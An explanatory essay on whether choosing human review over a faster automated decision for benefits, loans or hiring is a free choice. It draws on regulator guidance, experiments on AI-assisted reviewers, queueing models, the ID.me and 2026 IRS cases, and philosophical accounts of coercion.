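# Choosing human review when the automated decision is faster

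## Automated decision or human review: what people are asked to choose between

Public offices, insurers, lenders and employers increasingly use software to decide whether to approve a benefit claim or a loan, or whom to interview for a job. Some also offer a decision by a person, which usually takes longer. For example, a hardship fund's application form might ask someone behind on the rent to choose between an automated decision tomorrow and a caseworker's decision in about 30 days.

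On the automated route, a machine makes the decision without a person weighing the case first. On the human route, a person with authority to decide considers the case. The delay gap is the extra time people wait for a decision on the human route, which is 29 days here.

The fund could fairly argue that offering a caseworker takes nothing away from anyone. An applicant with rent due on Friday might reply that the offer is of little use if it means waiting. The main question is whether choosing human review is still a free choice when it takes longer. The answer affects who ends up on which route and whether the cases that most need a human reach one.

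It is unclear how many people face such a choice, but Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has figures for automated decisions in general. According to its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 1% of UK businesses, and 10% of large ones, reported making such decisions in 2024. The real share is probably higher, because firms report on themselves and many classify their systems as "decision support", meaning that a person decides with a machine's help. Most of the employers in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a 2026 report on recruitment tools, described their own hiring this way. The evidence the ICO saw suggested otherwise, since managers rarely seemed to look at candidates with low machine scores.

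### Opt-out, appeal and ban

"I want a human to decide" can mean several things. *The right to human decision*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, distinguishes three rights: to opt out of a machine's decision in favour of a human's, to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, and to keep machines out of certain decisions altogether. By the paper's count, governments with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed a right to a human decision in some form. But Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, found that no jurisdiction had defined the right precisely.

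An opt-out is a request, made before any decision, that a human decide instead of the machine. The hardship applicant who picks the caseworker is opting out. In its 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, the White House asked that people be able to opt out conveniently, "where appropriate", with a timely human alternative and no disadvantage for choosing it. Read strictly, that standard is demanding, because waiting 30 days instead of one looks like a disadvantage.

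An appeal is a request for a human to review an automated decision after it has been made. If a new decision is made without human involvement, that is a re-run. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank that automatically turns down a loan on its website but lets the customer phone to have a person reconsider. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) pointed out that, on one reading of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, someone who contests a decision without also asking for human intervention could get a re-run instead of an appeal.

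People often confuse opting out of an automated decision with appealing one. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on privacy law, describes a study of the GDPR's rule on automated decisions in which many people wrongly believed they could opt out in advance. Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope* explains that a business in California can offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead of an opt-out.

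Opting out of an automated decision delays everyone who does it, whatever the result, while an appeal delays only those who object to the decision. But people who appeal must first notice that the decision was wrong and be willing to fight it, and a refusal may well stand in the meantime. Hardly anyone appeals against a payment they should not have had. Appeals can also be slow. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), gives an organisation a month to act on a request, and two more if the request is complex. A hardship claimant who tried the automated decision first could therefore wait longer for a human than one who chose the caseworker at the start.

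A ban on automated decisions removes the choice. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Canada's federal directive on automated decisions requires a human to make the final decision at its two highest impact levels. Some bans cover only rejections. *AllotNet* (2026), which presents a model for allocating humanitarian aid, adopts the rule that the system may queue households for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. Under a full ban everyone waits for a human, so there is no delay gap and no question of whether people choose freely.

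The GDPR prohibits fully automated decisions with serious effects in principle, but according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, an organisation can get round the prohibition if the person consents and the organisation offers human intervention. The person then chooses between human review and an automated decision that they can appeal to a human.

### What counts as human review

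None of this helps much if the reviewer only clicks "approve", and regulators have tried to specify what the reviewer must do. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), also a draft, the reviewer should understand the system's limits, take account of the data behind the decision, have the discretion and authority to alter it, and step in before the organisation applies the decision. California's rule, which Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes, requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the machine's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. The requirements should also include enough time, because the reviewer cannot meet the others without it.

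Human review happens when a person weighs the facts of the case, not only the machine's output, and has enough competence, time and authority to reach a different result. This review takes place before any decision on the human route and after the machine's decision on an appeal.

Human review requires qualified people who have the authority to override the system in practice, not just in their job descriptions. In one of the White House's examples, a hospital refused a patient pain medication because its software had confused her medication history with her dog's. Even after she tracked down the explanation, the doctors were afraid to override the system, and she went without the medication.

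In a case study by the ICO, a recruitment tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the hiring manager can also open the candidates' own responses. The manager looks at the greens but only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button. It does not consider the decision solely automated when a recruiter starts from the tool's ranking but goes through every profile and set of responses, with the CVs to hand, before deciding. Seeing the tool's output first therefore does not by itself make a decision solely automated.

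Experiments support this mixed verdict. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, once alone and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. The AI's estimate influenced the final estimates nearly as much as the experts' own first judgement did. Giving an independent second opinion about half the weight is generally sensible, and the experts did better overall with the AI than without it. More worryingly, they gave up a correct assessment for the AI's wrong one at a rate of about 7%.

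The design of the review seems to matter a good deal. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested 66 law students on debt cases in which the defendant had not responded and the creditor wanted to win by default. Some students worked unaided, while others saw an AI system's recommendation on each legal requirement, with citations to the supporting passages in the court file. The students with the recommendations were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. A person who sees the machine's answer first can therefore still review the case, if the answer cites the file and the person checks the cited passages. However, the students had more time and resources than court staff get.

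Court staff also have little time for each case. Research attorneys at the Los Angeles court that supplied the cases spend an average of four minutes checking each one against more than a dozen requirements. The files run to about 55 pages, so this is a little over four seconds a page. The research assistants who audited the court's work took 14.1 minutes a case. In 188 cases that the court had granted, Worledge and colleagues found that 4% had major defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% should have ended in a smaller judgment, and 32% needed amendment first. We can't tell from the audit how many of these errors a slower reading would have caught, but it very likely would have caught some.

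A reviewer with seconds per case can spot a missing signature but not a contradiction on page 40. The right test is whether the reviewer could have found, in the time available, a fact that would change the result. Doctors who spend only seconds signing off each of an insurer's denials fail this test for any claim that depends on the medical record. Experts in the study by Rosbach and colleagues also relied more on the AI under time pressure. The AI did not mislead them more often, but when it did, their answers were further from the truth.

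The hardest case is Nevada, where an AI model drafts the human reviewer's decision. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* described the plan in March 2026. A state employee called a referee hears the evidence in a dispute over unemployment benefits. A Google-run AI tool then reviews the hearing material, checks the law and, in about five minutes, produces a ruling that the referee must sign. The contract requires the tool's decisions to be correct nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers. In testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed documents, but the agency's director said these faults had been fixed.

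The referee is in a much better position than the hiring manager, having sat through the hearing, but the signature amounts to review only if the referee checks the draft against the evidence and not just for typing errors. The claimant gets the same signed page either way. The agency expects checking to add 10 to 30 minutes, so a ruling would take 15 to 35 minutes, compared with anything from 10 minutes to several hours without the tool. That saves no time on the simplest cases. The savings come from complex cases, where half an hour is least likely to be enough. Okemwa's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* quotes Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, who thinks the time saving "only happens if the review is very cursory". That may be too strong, since some of the time saved could come from typing up the ruling, which doesn't benefit claimants.

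The agency does not ask claimants for consent, and according to *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, nobody can opt out. *The right to human decision* warns that deciders who are part human and part AI will blur the line between the two. An offer of "a human decision" is therefore incomplete unless the office also explains what the human will read and for how long.

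### An invented office with 1,000 claims

In an invented example, an office decides 1,000 claims for a hardship payment of £800 a month. The machine takes 1 day and a caseworker takes 30. The caseworker reads the whole file, which easily meets the definition of human review.

Of the 1,000 claims, 100 are hard, meaning that the machine is much more likely than usual to get them wrong, whether or not anyone can see this in advance. For example, the claimant's income may be irregular, or two documents may disagree in a way that a phone call would settle. The machine gets 2% of easy claims and 30% of hard ones wrong. The caseworker gets 5% of both wrong, since what is hard for the machine need not be hard for a person. If the machine decided every claim, it would make 48 errors, compared with 50 if the caseworker did.

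| | Claims | Machine's errors | Caseworker's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy claims | 900 | 18 | 45 |
| Hard claims | 100 | 30 | 5 |
| All claims | 1,000 | 48 | 50 |

Overall, the machine gets 4.8% of claims wrong and the caseworker 5%. An office that published only those two figures could truthfully say that its machine was slightly more accurate than its staff and 29 days faster. That would be sound guidance for 900 of the claimants. The other 100 face a 30% chance of a wrong decision from the machine and 5% from the caseworker, but they couldn't learn this from the published averages.

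The near-tie depends on the mix of claims. With no hard claims, the machine would make 20 errors and the caseworker 50, and their totals would be equal at about 107 hard claims in every 1,000. The Los Angeles audit suggests that a flat 5% error rate for the caseworker is generous. If the caseworker got 15% of the hard claims wrong, the caseworker's total would rise to 60, clearly worse than the machine's 48, but people with hard claims would still be half as likely to get a wrong decision from the caseworker as from the machine.

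### Where the evidence comes from

There is little direct evidence on how people choose between a fast automated decision and a slower human one. Research in three related fields helps, but each has a different gap.

Tax agencies have for years let people file electronically or on paper, and electronic returns are usually processed faster. Very large numbers of people make this choice and face a real delay if they file on paper, so it is useful for seeing who takes the slower option. But taxpayers are choosing only how to submit a return, not whether a person reviews it, and the same computer can assess a paper return.

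In automated claims handling, mostly in insurance, machines decide claims or help to decide them, and a human is available on appeal. This is the best place to look for what happens to hard cases. However, the insurer, not the claimant, usually chooses whether a machine or a person handles the claim, and the insurer saves money when it refuses a claim.

Consent research examines how meaningful a person's agreement is when refusing has a downside. People in those studies are mostly agreeing to share data or take part in research, and refusing rarely means waiting a month for money. Consent still has a legal role in automated decisions, because the ICO's draft guidance lists explicit consent as one of the conditions on which an organisation may base such a decision on especially sensitive data, such as health records.

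## What waiting costs and why the wait for a human grows

The hardship office charges nothing for a caseworker, but applicants pay for one by waiting 29 extra days. The price depends on what each day without the money costs them in late fees, interest or skipped meals. A claimant gains by choosing the human if

(machine's error rate − human's error rate) × value of the claim > daily cost of waiting × delay gap

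The left side is what the claimant can expect to save by avoiding the machine's extra mistakes, and the right side is what the claimant loses by waiting. Only wrongful refusals count as errors here, because a claimant the office pays by mistake loses nothing unless it later asks for the money back.

On a hard claim, the machine is wrong 30% of the time and the caseworker 5%, so for a payment of £800, human review is worth 0.25 × £800 = £200. If each day of waiting costs a claimant £8, the 29 extra days cost 29 × £8 = £232, and the claimant does better with the machine. At £2 a day, the wait costs £58 and is worth it. The break-even point is £200 ÷ 29, or about £6.90 a day. Two claimants with identical files and the same chance of a wrong refusal could therefore choose differently, because one of them can get through a month without the money.

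Whether waiting is worthwhile depends heavily on how the claim is valued. If the decision settles six months of payments instead of one, human review is worth £1,200, and waiting for it makes sense if each day costs less than about £41.

The calculation also assumes that claimants know their claims are hard, and most probably won't. On an easy claim the caseworker makes more mistakes than the machine, so choosing the caseworker loses the claimant £24 on average, even without counting the wait. A claimant who knows only that one claim in ten is hard would not gain on average from choosing a caseworker, even if there were no wait. If waiting costs a claimant £2 a day, a 29-day wait is worthwhile only when the chance of having a hard claim is at least about 37%. Telling people which features make a claim hard would probably help them more than shortening the wait by a few days.

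Assuming that each day of waiting does equal harm is also a simplification. For the applicant with rent due on Friday, waiting may do almost no harm until Friday and then a great deal at once, when the landlord adds a late fee or starts proceedings. Shortening the wait for human review from 30 days to 20 would not help this applicant, but shortening it to three might solve the problem.

Appeals reduce the initial value of human review. If they correct half of the machine's wrong refusals on hard claims, its effective error rate falls from 30% to 15%. Human review is then worth £80, and the break-even daily cost drops to about £2.76. This calculation still overstates the case for the machine, because it leaves out the weeks that an appeal takes.

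### What people give up for speed

Borrowing limits the cost of waiting, but only for people who can get a loan. A payday loan of £800 at 0.8% a day, the highest rate British rules allow, costs £6.40 a day, or about £186 over 29 days. That is slightly less than the £200 that a caseworker's review is worth on a hard claim, so someone who could get such a loan would be better off borrowing and waiting.

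In the US, refund anticipation loans show what some people will pay to avoid a delay. The lender advances a taxpayer's expected refund and charges a fee. If a borrower pays $65 to get a refund 13 days early, having the money sooner must be worth at least $5 a day to that person. A fee someone has paid is better evidence than a survey answer, although some borrowers may have other motives, such as needing the refund to pay the tax preparer. The fee also buys only speed, since borrowers don't give up a human decision to get the money sooner.

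*Worse Than Human?* (Bambauer and Risch, 2022) is the most direct test of whether people will give up a human decider for speed. The researchers surveyed 3,971 Americans on an online work platform. Each person read about one of four decisions: a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial, a disputed traffic fine or a coffee-shop gift card. The researchers randomly assigned each person a human or an algorithm, described how the two compared, and offered the chance to switch. When the two were equally fast, 48% chose the algorithm, compared with 57% when the algorithm was faster.

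Speed changed the choice of about one person in eleven. The effect was similar for the more serious decisions. In the clinical trial example, the share choosing the algorithm rose from 45% to 55%. For the traffic fine it rose from 40% to 48.5%, so a small majority still chose the slower human. Better terms had a larger effect than speed. When the human and the algorithm offered the same terms at the same speed, 38% chose the algorithm. Making the algorithm faster raised that to 47%, while giving it better terms, such as a lower fine, raised it to 57%.

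The starting assignment also affected people's choices more than speed did. When the algorithm was faster, 67% of the people who started with it kept it, but only 46% of those who started with the human switched to it. The difference was 21 percentage points, compared with 9 for speed. An office could therefore get more people to choose the automated decision by making it the default than by making it faster.

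Nobody in this survey actually waited, and Bambauer and Risch acknowledge that their participants faced no real trade-off. Bambauer and Risch also tested only two settings, equal speed and a faster algorithm, so we can't tell from their results how many people would drop out as a wait grows from a week to a month.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, studied the opt-out with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of options whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choice. The 1,919 participants, all US job seekers, chose between hiring systems. The chance to ask for a human evaluation from the outset raised the probability that someone picked a system by 12.9 percentage points. Giving a human a part in the decision raised it by 27.2 points,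 about as much as cutting wrongful rejections of qualified applicants from 30% to 10%.

These are large effects, but the study didn't vary speed, and it presented every feature as having no downside. We can tell from the 0.129 that people like having an opt-out under those conditions, but not how many would use one that takes a month.

The study also found that the opt-out's pull hardly changed as wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%. Under the price formula, a human is worth more when the machine makes more mistakes, so the pull should have grown. Participants couldn't have done this calculation because they didn't know how accurate the human alternative was. But the pull of an appeal, which corrects errors more directly, hardly changed either. People may doubt that appeals work when a system errs a lot, or they may want a human partly for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as being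 treated with respect.

If so, that value belongs on the left side of the formula. Suppose the claimant whose wait costs £8 a day would pay £40 to have a person hear them out. The human route is then worth £240, so a wait that costs £232 becomes worthwhile, by £8.

Speed may matter more than who reviews the case, at least on appeal. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Lyons and colleagues, *What's the appeal?*, in which rejected borrowers gave more weight to the type and speed of a review than to the reviewer's identity. Unlike those borrowers, someone deciding whether to opt out of an automated decision may still expect approval.

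People give speed less weight in experiments where they actually wait. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, first asked 400 people about a recent customer service problem. Most chatbot users had waited less than a minute, but the chatbots had solved only 34% to 42% of their problems, compared with 79% to 87% for live agents. Chatbots have improved since, but the hardship office's machine also offers claimants a fast first attempt that may fail.

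The researchers then paid participants to choose between a live agent and a chatbot. They had to queue for the agent, who always solved the problem. The chatbot answered at once but failed with a known probability, and then they had to queue for an agent anyway. The payment was the same either way, so the choice affected only how long they spent. Participants chose the chatbot less often than they would have if they had only wanted to minimize their average time.

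Most of the reluctance remained when the researchers removed the labels and offered two anonymous channels, which suggests that it was not mainly a preference for human contact. Participants disliked not knowing how long the process would take and being passed from one stage to the next. Dislike of the algorithm itself added to their reluctance only when the waits were long.

An automated decision followed by an appeal has the same two-stage structure. On a hard claim, the machine takes a day and leaves a 30% chance of needing an appeal. If the appeal takes 30 days, the average is 1 + 0.30 × 30 = 10 days, against 30 for the caseworker. A claimant who cared only about average time would choose the machine. The experiments suggest that some claimants would choose the caseworker anyway, to have one process with a clear end. This is a considerable extrapolation, because the experiments were run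 online and no participant's rent depended on the result.

Kagan and colleagues also found that showing people the average total wait in each channel made them use the chatbot more. An office that prints "1 day" and "30 days" next to its two boxes gives people useful information, but it is also likely to push them towards the machine, including those with hard claims, for whom the one-day answer is least reliable.

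An office could measure how much money its own claimants would give up to avoid a longer wait. *Chasing Tails* (2026), a study of how people respond to uncertain waits, shows one way to do this. Participants worked through six problems, each with 21 choices between a smaller sum after a short wait and a larger sum after a wait that was typically longer. The point at which someone switches from one to the other shows roughly how much they would give up to avoid the extra wait. Claimants' answers might differ a lot between the week before rent is due and the week after.

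### Why a smaller human route is slower

The office largely determines the delay gap through staffing. In the model in *Customer Service Operations* (2026), the number of live agents and the chatbot's ability determine the waits, and customers consider those waits when choosing a channel. A customer who finds the agent busy either leaves or turns to the chatbot. A firm that employs too few agents will therefore see more people use the chatbot, though not necessarily because they prefer it.

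Queueing theory explains why this can get worse as people leave the human route. In the simplest model, cases arrive at random and one desk handles them in order. The average time from arrival to decision, in days, is

1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

where capacity is the number of cases that the desk could decide in a day if it were never idle. An office that can decide 10 claims a day and receives 9 takes 1 ÷ (10 − 9) = 1 day on average.

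If half the applicants move to the machine and the office lets half its caseworkers go, it can decide 5 claims a day and receives 4.5. The remaining staff are as busy as before, at 90% of capacity, but the average time a claim spends in the office doubles to 1 ÷ (5 − 4.5) = 2 days, even though nobody is working more slowly. In this model, an office at 90% of capacity holds an average of nine files, whatever its size. The smaller office clears 4.5 files a day instead of nine, so a file stays for an average of two days instead of one.

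Halving both numbers doubles the wait in an office of any size, so a human route that took 30 days would take 60. It would then take 59 days longer than the machine, up from 29, and someone with a hard claim should wait only if each day costs them at most £3.39, down from £6.90. A claimant with a daily cost of £5 would have chosen the caseworker before but now does better with the machine, even though the claim is the same and the machine still has a 30% chance of getting it wrong.

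If some people give up on the smaller office and arrivals fall from 4.5 a day to 4, the average time drops from 2 days back to 1, as long as the office keeps its staff. But a manager who sees that the staff are now busy only 80% of the time may cut capacity to about 4.4 claims a day, which makes them 90% busy again and raises the average time to 2.25 days. More claimants then leave, and the manager has a reason to cut again. The office can break this cycle by staffing for a maximum wait instead of a target workload.

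Keeping the average wait at one day costs money because capacity must exceed arrivals by one claim a day. Staff are idle 10% of the time with 9 arrivals a day, 18% with 4.5, and 50% with one. If the wait is to stay the same, each decision therefore costs more when fewer claims go to human review.

The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has paid for this kind of idle time on its phone lines. In the IRS's *Highlights a largely successful filing season and priorities for 2027* (2026), the National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads an independent office within the agency, says that ambitious targets for answering calls in past years left employees waiting for the phone to ring for more than a million hours a year, while paper cases piled up. Keeping staff available wastes less time if they have other work that they can put down when a claim arrives.

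An office can also misjudge how many people will switch to the machine. Suppose it expects half of its 9 daily applicants to switch and cuts capacity to 5 claims a day, but only 3.5 switch. It now receives 5.5 claims a day and can decide 5, so the backlog keeps growing. *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, the journal version of the study by Kagan and colleagues, warns that firms that fail to anticipate customers' reluctance can make poor staffing decisions and end up with higher costs.

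Averages understate the problem for some people. In the simple queue, about one case in seven takes more than twice the average time, so if the human route averages 30 days, about one claimant in seven waits more than 60. Someone who could barely manage a month may choose the automated decision because of that risk.

Real offices have many desks and take urgent cases first, and some people withdraw while waiting. The model leaves out these details, so its exact numbers are only a rough guide. But when a real office is close to capacity, small changes in staff or demand still have large effects on the wait.

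### Four hours for a video call

In 2021, many American states used the company ID.me to confirm the identity of people claiming unemployment benefits. Its facial recognition software could not verify 10% to 15% of users, and the company sent them to a video call with its staff. In April 2021, the wait for a call averaged more than four hours in 14 of the 21 states with data, and nearly ten hours in North Dakota, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (2022).

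Most of these users had failed the automated check, so the figures show how long the wait for a human can get, but not how many people would choose to wait. The staff also confirmed only identities and did not decide claims.

A human route that takes a machine's failures is particularly easy to overload. If 100 people a day use an automated check, 10% fail it, and the staff can handle 11 calls a day, people take an average of one day to get through the simple queue. If the failure rate rises to 10.9%, the average becomes ten days. Someone watching only the machine's success rate would not expect such a long delay, because that rate has only fallen from 90% to 89.1%.

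The burden of a wait also depends on how people have to wait. ID.me had removed the option to book appointments because it was "hindering efficiency", and it offered no callbacks. Four hours in an online queue were far harder than four hours before a booked call, especially for someone using a shared computer in a library. Similarly, a 30-day wait for a caseworker would be easier if claimants knew the decision date and could show it to a landlord.

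In New Jersey the average wait was six minutes. The state had also hired another company that let people prove their identity in person, and the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis treats this as evidence for in-person options. One state is weak evidence, since New Jersey may have differed in other ways. But the in-person option could plausibly explain the short wait, because removing even a modest share of people from an overloaded queue can shorten it a lot.

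### The 2026 American tax season

One route can slow down while another keeps its speed, as the IRS's 2026 filing season shows. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reports in *2026 Filing Season* (2026) that refunds by paper cheque and by direct deposit both took an average of 13 days in 2025. In 2026 direct deposits still took 13 days, but cheques took 36.

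A policy change caused this delay, not a queue. A presidential order had required the government to stop paying by cheque, so the IRS held back refunds for people who gave no bank details. It sent them a notice giving them 30 days to provide an account, and if they didn't, it posted a cheque after six weeks. An agency can therefore lengthen the slower route by changing a rule, even if it loses no staff.

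By early April the number of refund cheques issued had fallen by more than 80%, from 2,816,000 to 493,000. Some people surely switched to direct deposit because of the delay. Direct deposits rose by over 10 million, but the IRS also issued over 8 million more refunds in total, so we can't tell from the rise how many people switched.

Many of the others were still waiting. The season opened on January 26 and a cheque took at least six weeks, so people who filed without bank details after late February were very unlikely to have received one by early April unless the IRS had granted them an exception. The GAO reports that the IRS had sent about 4.2 million notices by early May and had delayed millions of refunds. The 36-day average covers only cheques that had gone out, so the full average is probably longer. Treating a fall in use of the slow route as a measure of people's preferences risks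 the same mistake, because people still in the queue look just like people who have left it.

Getting out of the queue was also difficult. The notice told people to use an online account to add bank details or request a cheque, but most taxpayers have no such account. According to the IRS release, the notice also left out information people needed to make the request and didn't mention that they could make it by phone. Some people, including those without a bank account, could not switch at all.

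Paper tax returns slowed down for a different reason. The average processing time for an individual paper return rose from 16 days in 2025 to 30 in 2026, well beyond the agency's limit of 13 working days. The processing unit had 18% fewer staff, and its system for these returns could not handle the new year's forms for the first six weeks of 2026.

The queue formula helps separate these two causes. The number of paper returns of all kinds also fell, by 19%, so there was about as much paper per worker as before. Under the formula, shrinking capacity and arrivals together by that much would raise a 16-day average to about 20 days. The system failure therefore probably explains most of the remaining increase, though the formula is too crude to give exact shares. The two causes are also partly linked, because IRS officials attributed the late systems to the loss of experienced IT purchasing staff.

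The 14 extra days show what happens to a slow route when an agency moves its attention and staff elsewhere, but they don't measure how long people would wait for a person's judgement, since filing on paper doesn't get anyone a human review of the merits.

Phone calls are closer to a request for a human. The IRS received 4% fewer calls across all its lines than in 2025, but its staff answered 20% fewer, and the average time on hold rose from 8 minutes to 14. Callers fared worst on the line for people whose returns the agency had frozen on suspicion of identity theft. They had to prove who they were to get their refunds, but staff answered only 19% of the line's 2.4 million calls. Like most of ID.me's video callers, they were waiting for a human because an automated filter had stopped them.

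### When automation shortens the human queue

Automation can also shorten the wait for a human if it takes over some of the work and the staff stay. For example, a digital physiotherapy app that treats simple back pain could let physiotherapists see everyone else sooner, depending on how many physiotherapists remain and which patients the app takes.

For example, suppose the hardship office receives 9 claims a day, one in ten is hard, and a hard claim takes a caseworker three times as long as an easy one. If the machine decides half of the claims, all of them easy, the remaining 4.5 include every hard claim, so the caseworker's average claim takes about 17% longer to decide.

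| What the office does | Claims it can decide a day | Claims arriving a day | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine yet | 10 | 9 | 1 day |
| Machine added, all staff stay | 8.6 | 4.5 | A quarter of a day |
| Machine added, 64% of staff stay | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1 day |
| Machine added, half of staff stay | 4.3 | 4.5 | Keeps growing |

With the same machine, the wait depends on how many staff the office keeps. If they all stay, the wait falls by three quarters. The office could cut about a third of them without making anyone wait longer. But if it cuts half of them because half of the claims have gone, it can no longer keep up, and the backlog grows by about one claim every working week.

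The example assumes that the easy claims go to the automated system. If claimants choose their own route, some people with hard claims will choose the automated decision because they can't wait, and the caseworkers will be left with more of the easy claims. The queue for human review may then move faster because hard claims that should have gone to a caseworker have left it.

Software can also make caseworkers faster. If AI recommendations sped them up by about a quarter, as they did the law students tested by Worledge and colleagues, the small office that can decide 5 claims a day could decide about 6.3. With 4.5 claims arriving a day, the average time from arrival to decision would fall from 2 days to a little over half a day. A modest gain in speed greatly shortens the wait when an office is nearly full, provided that the caseworkers still read the file.

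The IRS offers a partial example. In 2026 it lowered its target for answering calls on the lines its accounts staff cover, so that they could spend more time on letters. Automated systems, mostly voice bots, handled 41% of the calls it answered, up from 34%. Taxpayers sent 7 million letters, up from 6.4 million in 2025, but the number of unanswered letters fell from 7.6 million to 6.8 million, and the share of those that were late fell from 64% to 59%.

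IRS officials credit the lower phone target for this, and the GAO doesn't estimate how much the bots contributed. Callers on the same lines also waited longer, 8 minutes on average instead of 3. The Taxpayer Advocate had recommended a modest cut in the target and thinks it helped many people whose cases would otherwise have dragged on. That seems right, since getting a letter answered weeks earlier is worth five more minutes on hold.

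## When a choice between two routes counts as free

People who take an automated decision to avoid a long wait may say afterwards that they had no real choice, which could mean several things. The office coerced them if it threatened to make them worse off for asking for a caseworker. Their choice was involuntary, whoever was to blame, if they took the automated decision only because they had no acceptable alternative. The office exploited them if it used their urgent need to get more out of them than was fair, and it manipulated them if it misled them or took advantage of a lapse in judgement.

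Each complaint can hold without the others, and they call for different remedies. Consider four versions of the hardship office, all with a machine that takes one day:

- In the added-machine office, caseworkers took 30 days before the machine arrived and still do.
- In the longer-wait office, caseworkers took 10 days until the machine arrived and now take 30.
- In the unlawful-wait office, caseworkers have always taken 30 days, although the legal limit is 15.
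- In the eviction office, the 30-day wait is lawful and unchanged, but the claimant's landlord will evict them in two weeks.

### Threats, offers and baselines

Most recent work on coercion starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* condenses into a list of conditions. By those conditions, the office coerces claimants roughly when it wants to keep them from asking for a caseworker, it credibly tells them it will respond to a request with something that makes asking less attractive, and they don't ask, partly to avoid that consequence.

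Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline, the situation against which we judge whether the proposal makes someone better or worse off. A threat would leave people who refuse below the baseline, and an offer would not. The wording doesn't show which one it is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a robber and a drug company could both say "your money or your life".

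Nozick's best-known example shows how hard it can be to choose a baseline. A slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because the owner has no right to beat anyone. Kiener, in *Coercion*, calls these the statistical and moral baselines. Nozick thought that when they differ we should use the baseline the recipient prefers, so the slave faces a threat.

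Feinberg (1986) reached the opposite conclusion in *Harm to Self*. He argued that you can't threaten people with something that was going to happen to them anyway, and that the baseline is what they can reasonably expect from general practice. If boatmen normally rescue drowning swimmers for free, one who demands $10,000 first is making a threat. If boatmen on that lake were normally pirates, the same demand would be an offer.

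Usual practice is a poor baseline for judging a public office, because an office that breaks the law for long enough can make its breach the usual practice. Feinberg thought that offers can coerce too, so he wasn't excusing such conduct. But people who complain about a public service usually mean that it has failed to give them what it owes, and a baseline of usual practice doesn't take that into account.

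Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) uses a moral baseline to identify threats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wertheimer counted a proposal as a threat if it would leave people who refuse it worse off than they ought to be, which often means violating their rights. The threat coerces them only if they also have no reasonable choice but to give in.

David Zimmerman suggested asking whether people would want to receive the proposal. A robber's victim would rather not have met the robber, while the slave would welcome a chance to avoid the beating. The three tests lead to different conclusions about the four offices.

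| | Usual practice | What the office owes | Would claimants want the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added machine | Offer | Offer, if 30 days is reasonable | Yes, so an offer |
| Longer wait | Threat | Depends on the time limit | Some would and some wouldn't |
| Unlawful wait | Offer | Threat | Yes, so an offer |
| Eviction | Offer | Offer, if 30 days is reasonable | Yes, so an offer |

### Which complaint holds in which office

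The office that added the machine coerces nobody. People who ask for a caseworker wait exactly as long as before, and if 30 days is a reasonable time, the office doesn't owe them a faster decision. They may be disappointed that only the machine is quick, but that doesn't make the offer a threat.

The longer-wait office is harder to judge. Nozick imagined a dealer who tells a regular customer, an addict, that he will sell him drugs today only if he beats someone up. Nozick thought this was partly a threat to withhold the usual supply, whereas the same proposal from a stranger would be only an offer. *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), a university course handout, argues instead that the dealer has only changed the terms, like a shop that raises the price of bread. According to *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), from the same course, Harry Frankfurt similarly held that a merchant who raises prices leaves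 customers worse off but is only making a poorer offer.

That works for shops, because customers have no right to cheap bread and can usually buy it elsewhere. Hardship claimants can't take their claims to another office, and this one owes them a decision. The longer wait is therefore a threat if the office owed people a decision in about 10 days, or if it could still manage 10 days but holds files back to move people to the automated decision. If the wait grew because half the caseworkers happened to retire that month, it is worse service but not a threat.

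Many claimants wouldn't want the old office back. On the error rates used earlier, the machine is faster and more accurate on easy claims, so the 900 claimants with easy claims gain from the change. On a hard claim, the caseworker's review is worth £200 more than the machine's and used to take nine days longer, so it was the better choice for anyone whose wait cost less than about £22 a day. Those people are worse off because waiting for a caseworker now costs them three times as much. At £5 a day, the cost has risen from £50 to £150. A survey could accurately show that most claimants prefer the new arrangement without resolving these people's complaint.

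In the unlawful-wait office, as in the slave example, people have got used to a wrong, so relief from it looks like a favour. But the office owes them a decision within the legal limit, so it is in effect threatening to keep them waiting 15 days past that limit unless they take the machine's decision.

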